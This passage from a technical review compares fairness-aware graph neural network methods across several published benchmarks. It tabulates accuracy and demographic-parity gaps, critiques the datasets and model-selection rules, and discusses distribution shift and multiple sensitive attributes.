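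| FairWalk | other: balances random walks | 64.9 / 0.6 | 61.5 / 0.3 | 54.1 / 3.4 | 55.5 / 6.2 | 72.1 / 4.7 |
| CrossWalk | other: steers walks across groups | 59.0 / 1.8 | 63.0 / 0.2 | 51.4 / 0.4 | 54.5 / 6.4 | 82.9 / 5.1 |

FairGNN or FairVGNN had the highest AUC on four of the five graphs, but neither had the smallest fairness gap on any of them. FairWalk or CrossWalk had the smallest gap on three, but both methods ignore node features. On German, their AUCs were close to chance, so their predictions were of little use to any group.

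EDITS is the closest method here to a penalty-based one. It beat FairGNN on both measures on German and roughly tied with it on Recidivism. On Credit, EDITS had a higher AUC, but its fairness gap was four times as large as FairGNN's.

Some of the smallest reported gaps are probably too low. CrossWalk's gap on Pokec-n is 0.21 points with a standard deviation of 1.63, but three non-negative numbers that average 0.21 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.36. Gaps in opposite directions probably cancelled out in the averages. If the runs were normally distributed, a typical gap would be about 1.3 points. The figure for EDITS on German, 0.18 ± 1.78, has the same problem.

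Dong and colleagues also ranked the methods by their average position on AUC and ΔDP, using graphs where memory did not run out. Only on German, Credit and Recidivism did every method run within memory. They recommend FairWalk and CrossWalk when a small gap between groups matters most, FairVGNN, EDITS, FairEdit or NIFTY for balancing fairness with utility, and FairGNN when utility should also be similar across groups.

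The other three methods penalise violations of individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for similar people. Such penalties can widen the gap between groups. On the German dataset, one of them, REDRESS, raised ΔDP from 33.0 to 42.3 points.

### Eight methods on knowledge graphs

*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) combines eight methods with four encoders and three rules for choosing the final epoch. Three of its nine graphs are new and come from YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, which are large public databases of facts. In these three, each node is a person, each link is a relation such as parent or child, and the task is to predict occupation. The sensitive attribute is gender on Wikidata and Western or non-Western nationality on the other two.

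Sasaki tuned every run, but the published search spaces range from 40 combinations for FairGB, which rebalances the training groups, to 844,800 for FairGNN, with 1,152 for the undebiased encoder. The same number of trials could therefore cover every combination for one method but only a small fraction for another.

The table shows accuracy and ΔDP with a GCN at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. FairGB ran out of memory on all three graphs, and BIND, which removes training nodes that add to the bias, did not finish within 24 hours. The last row follows from the published label counts.

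| Method | Approach | YAGO | DBpedia | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | no debiasing | 69.9 / 24.4 | 54.9 / 10.0 | 67.1 / 2.0 |
| FairGNN | hybrid | 66.5 / 18.8 | 56.7 / 13.9 | 66.5 / 0.2 |
| FairSIN | adversary with altered features | 71.1 / 22.1 | 60.0 / 18.0 | 73.0 / 21.1 |
| NIFTY | other: matches nodes to altered copies | 71.3 / 23.1 | 59.1 / 14.7 | 67.8 / 5.4 |
| Undersampling | other: drops training nodes | 69.5 / 23.6 | 56.7 / 11.9 | 72.2 / 19.5 |
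| FairDrop | other: deletes links | 61.6 / 12.5 | 56.0 / 7.1 | 66.7 / 2.0 |
| Same label for everyone | | 51.9 / 0 | 61.1 / 0 | 66.8 / 0 |

Sasaki concludes that accuracy and fairness conflict more on knowledge graphs than on other graphs. Across all settings, the correlation between accuracy and ΔDP ranged from 0.67 to 0.88 on the three knowledge graphs and from −0.33 to 0.38 on the other six graphs.

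On Wikidata, the data explains much of the conflict between parity and accuracy. About 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians, so by Zhao and Gordon's bound, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 56 percentage points under parity. FairGNN has a gap of 0.2, but it is only as accurate as a model that gives everyone the same label. On DBpedia, every method in the table was less accurate than such a model.

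YAGO is the better test because the two groups' base rates differ by only 2 points. On YAGO, FairDrop halved the fairness gap but lowered accuracy by 8 points, while FairSIN and NIFTY hardly changed the gap. These results are noisy. Sasaki reports variances, apparently computed on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied by 100, which would give FairDrop's gap on YAGO a standard deviation of 10 points. FairDrop's scores on the large Pokec-n graph fit this reading because they match what four ordinary runs and one run that gave every node the same label would produce.

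FairSIN and FairGNN both train a discriminator, but in Sasaki's average rankings FairSIN was among the most accurate methods and FairGNN among the fairest. These rankings therefore don't match the pattern from the 2024 benchmark, in which adversarial methods kept more utility and left larger fairness gaps.

### Running time and memory

Dong and colleagues found that most fair GNNs take noticeably longer to train than a plain GNN. EDITS was the slowest of the group fairness methods because it optimises every link in the graph. It ran out of memory on four of the seven graphs, as did FairEdit. FairVGNN failed on both co-author networks, and FairGNN failed only on the larger one, which has about 130,000 nodes.

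The choice of encoder can affect GPU memory use more than the adversary does. On the large Pokec-z graph, Sasaki measured 5.2 GB for a plain GCN and 4.9 GB for FairGNN. With H2GCN, an encoder designed for graphs where neighbours differ, they used 15.8 and 16.6 GB. H2GCN was also much slower with every method.

Penalties on predictions are cheap, as the GNN-FC tests showed. Adversarial methods vary: in the GRAFair experiments, FairGNN was much faster than FairVGNN.

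### Graphs whose links add little

Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024) object in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* that the links in German, Credit and Bail, which join people with similar records, mostly repeat information already in the features.

Their counts of each type of link make it possible to check how much a link reveals about the label:

| Graph | Links between people with different labels | Expected by chance |
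|---|---|---|
| German | 41% | 42% |
| Credit | 26% | 34% |
| Bail | 23% | 47% |

On German, a link between two clients reveals almost nothing about whether their labels match. Links on Bail are informative, but the features contain the same information.

Qian and colleagues then compared GNNs with an MLP, which ignores the links. They tuned all the models and chose the final epoch by the same rule. The table shows AUC and ΔDP, averaged over five runs:

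| Graph | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 72.5 / 7.3 | 73.8 / 36.7 | 62.5 / 1.8 | 69.3 / 4.8 |
| Bail | 90.7 / 0.8 | 88.8 / 7.4 | 89.1 / 7.3 | 81.3 / 5.0 |
| Credit | 71.4 / 2.3 | 67.6 / 11.5 | 69.0 / 4.4 | 68.9 / 8.6 |
| Pokec-z | 70.8 / 2.8 | 74.9 / 4.8 | 70.7 / 2.4 | 70.5 / 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | 72.1 / 6.6 | 74.9 / 7.8 | 70.4 / 5.8 | 68.8 / 5.7 |
| NBA | 72.5 / 4.0 | 77.0 / 2.0 | 76.3 / 1.9 | 69.3 / 6.2 |

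On Bail and Credit, the MLP beat every GNN on both measures. A developer with this data would have no reason to use a graph, so a fair GNN that succeeds there is mostly undoing harm that the graph caused.

In Qian and colleagues' own results, the GCN's AUC was about 3 to 4.5 points above the MLP's on the last three graphs. This contradicts their broader claim that all six graphs lack meaningful links. On the Pokec graphs, however, debiasing removed this advantage. FairGNN's AUC was no better than the MLP's, and its gap was less than a point smaller. FairGNN kept most of the benefit of the links only on NBA.

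Results averaged over several datasets in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) also favour models without a graph. Reweighting the training examples, with no graph, gave an accuracy of 70.3% and a ΔDP of 5.2 points. FairGNN had the same ΔDP and an accuracy of 68.0%. An MLP trained against an adversary had a ΔDP of 12.6 points, compared with 8.5 for a plain MLP. The standard deviations of these ΔDP values are 5 to 10 points, so their order is uncertain.

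Even graphs with the same name can differ between benchmarks. The Credit graph has 200,526 links (about 13 neighbours per person) in Dong and colleagues' benchmark and 1,421,858 links (about 95 per person) in Qian and colleagues' benchmark.

### Results on the replacement graphs

Qian and colleagues built seven graphs whose links improve predictions but also widen the gap between groups. Two are synthetic, and three are versions of German, Bail and Credit with altered links. To make New German, they deleted 4,000 links between good-risk and bad-risk clients of the same gender and added 2,500 between clients with the same gender and risk label.

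The last two come from Twitter. Sport has 3,508 professional basketball and baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute, and the task is to predict the sport. Occupation has 6,951 people in psychology or computer science, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and the task is to predict the field.

The table gives accuracy and ΔDP, with base rate differences calculated from the published group sizes.

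| Graph | Base rate difference | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 0.7 | 78.8 / 1.8 | 87.0 / 11.0 | 85.1 / 1.8 | 80.2 / 15.8 |
| Syn-2 | 11.7 | 71.0 / 10.5 | 79.0 / 22.0 | 74.7 / 1.2 | 73.1 / 31.9 |
| New German | 7.5 | 71.4 / 7.3 | 82.1 / 24.5 | 77.5 / 18.9 | 74.4 / 4.3 |
| New Bail | 7.5 | 88.1 / 0.8 | 92.2 / 10.0 | 91.6 / 9.3 | 80.5 / 5.4 |
| New Credit | 5.6 | 76.9 / 2.3 | 82.6 / 16.9 | 79.0 / 6.8 | 75.7 / 6.9 |
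| Sport | 85.5 | 66.9 / 30.4 | 95.2 / 81.1 | 94.5 / 78.5 | 89.0 / 70.2 |
| Occupation | 33.5 | 78.6 / 21.4 | 81.7 / 25.2 | 80.9 / 22.8 | 78.1 / 20.9 |

FairGNN was more accurate than NIFTY on all seven graphs, but NIFTY had the smaller gap on four. FairGNN did best on the synthetic graphs, where it removed 84% and 95% of the GCN's gap and was still more accurate than the MLP. On New Bail, Sport and Occupation, it hardly reduced the gap.

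The new graphs also have weaknesses. In the three altered ones, the designers used the true labels to decide which links to add and delete, which gives the GCN its advantage over the MLP. On Sport, race and sport almost coincide, so even a perfect classifier would have a ΔDP of 85.5 points, and demographic parity is a poor target. The equal opportunity gap on that graph was only 3.5 points for the GCN and 2.2 for FairGNN.

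### Choosing one model from a training run

To measure how much the choice of final epoch matters, Qian and colleagues applied three published rules to FairGNN. Each cell shows accuracy and ΔDP:

| Rule | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | NBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest epoch above set levels of accuracy and AUC | 69.6 / 1.4 | 69.9 / 0.7 | 71.4 / 1.0 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.5 / 4.1 | 68.0 / 1.2 | 71.4 / 4.5 |
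| Highest validation AUC | 68.2 / 4.8 | 69.7 / 3.2 | 56.8 / 2.7 |

The first rule gave gaps 63–78% smaller than the third with no loss of accuracy, a difference large enough to decide most published comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues had used the second rule for their own method, NIFTY, and the third for FairGNN in the same experiment.

Qian and colleagues propose that every method keep the fairest epoch whose validation accuracy, AUC and F1 are all close to their best values. They describe starting with a threshold of 95% of the best value and relaxing it to 90%. As printed, however, the procedure always continues to 90%, so a model that peaks at an AUC of 75 may lose up to 7.5 points.

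Sasaki estimated how much of the variation in ΔDP comes from each choice, using Shapley values, which divide a total among the factors that contribute to it:

| Graphs | Method | Encoder | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and Bail | 55% | 7% | 38% |
| Pokec | 84% | 1% | 15% |
| Knowledge graphs | 49% | 4% | 47% |

On the knowledge graphs, the stopping rule mattered about as much as the debiasing method. The encoder had little effect on ΔDP, but on Credit and Bail it accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy and 39% of the variation in the equal opportunity gap.

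Changing both the graph encoder and the rule for selecting models can reverse a method's fairness ranking. On DBpedia, FairSIN had the largest demographic parity gap (ΔDP) of any method, 18.0 points, when it used a GCN and models were selected for accuracy alone. It had the smallest, 0.2 points, when it used H2GCN and models were selected for both accuracy and small fairness gaps, but its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 52.5%.

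### Single points and whole curves

A table with one row per method shows each at a single fairness weight λ, which is only one point on its trade-off curve. Take two invented methods, each trained with two weights:

| Method | Weight | ΔDP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | 4.8 | 75% |
| A | high | 1.9 | 66% |
| B | low | 4.7 | 73% |
| B | high | 1.8 | 71% |

If the developer requires a ΔDP of at most 5 points, A is 2 points more accurate. If the limit is 2 points, B is 5 points more accurate. An evaluation that covered only the low weights would favor A, and one that covered only the high weights would favor B.

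The choice of cutoff also affects the ranking in Kariotakis and Konar's link prediction results. They note that FairProp has the smallest gap on every graph among methods that keep at least 98% of the AUC of APPNP, its undebiased counterpart. On Citeseer, a graph transformer called FairGP kept 97.7% and had a gap of 0.001, against 0.002 for FairProp. With a 97% cutoff, FairGP would have ranked first there, though by a negligible margin.

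Combining the two measures into one score does not solve the problem. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the distance from the ideal point, the square root of (1 − accuracy)² + ΔDP². At 70% accuracy, reducing ΔDP from 5 points to zero improves this score only as much as gaining 0.4 points of accuracy. In the invented example, this score would rank A with the low weight first, whatever limit the developer had to meet.

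Results for the same method vary a lot between papers, probably because the weights, selection rules and data versions differ. For example, FairGNN's ΔDP on German was 1.8 points in tests by Qian and colleagues, 14.2 in tests by Dong and colleagues, and 38.3 in the GRAFair paper.

Papers still rarely plot whole trade-off curves, but *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) does. It covers retraining after people ask for their data to be removed, and plots the best combinations of accuracy and ΔDP from a grid search for FairGNN, NIFTY, EDITS and others. Its own method had the best curve on all three datasets.

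A more typical paper, *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025), reports that its method reduced ΔDP on German by 98.8% compared with a GCN. Approving every client would reduce ΔDP to zero, so this figure alone doesn't show that the method's predictions are useful.

### New data and several attributes

All three graph benchmarks train and test on nodes of the same graph. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, finds that in nearly every field GNNs perform worse when the data changes, for example in the graph's size, links, features or label balance. That finding concerns utility, and the fairness benchmarks do not measure whether the gap between groups also grows.

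The two families could respond differently to a shift. An adversarially trained encoder has fixed weights, so it can't adjust if a feature becomes a stronger proxy for the sensitive attribute. FairProp recalculates the group means for each graph, so it would keep them equal after a shift if the new nodes' sensitive attributes are known. FatraGNN, a 2024 method that Sasaki describes but did not test, addresses shifts by generating strongly biased graphs and training the encoder to keep each group's embeddings close to those from the original graph.

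There is also little evidence on debiasing for several attributes at once. *A Boolean Function-Theoretic Framework for Expressivity in GNNs* (2026) observes that most methods assume one known attribute and ignore groups defined by more than one, such as older women. *A Deep Latent Factor Graph Clustering with Fairness-Utility Trade-off Perspective* (2025) explains, for graph clustering, that the number of such groups is the product of the number of categories in each attribute. Two genders, five regions and four age brackets make 40 groups. On the NBA graph, that would leave about ten players per group, too few to estimate a divergence penalty well or train a discriminator.

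Kariotakis and Konar prove their bounds for any number of groups. FairProp's exact projection needs only each group's mean, so it could treat every combination of attribute values as a group. The relaxed version, which tolerates a small difference in means, needs an iterative algorithm when there are more than two groups. Earlier tests with several attributes covered Bose and Hamilton's adversarial filters and MAPPING's joint penalty, but they used different graphs and tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the two approaches.
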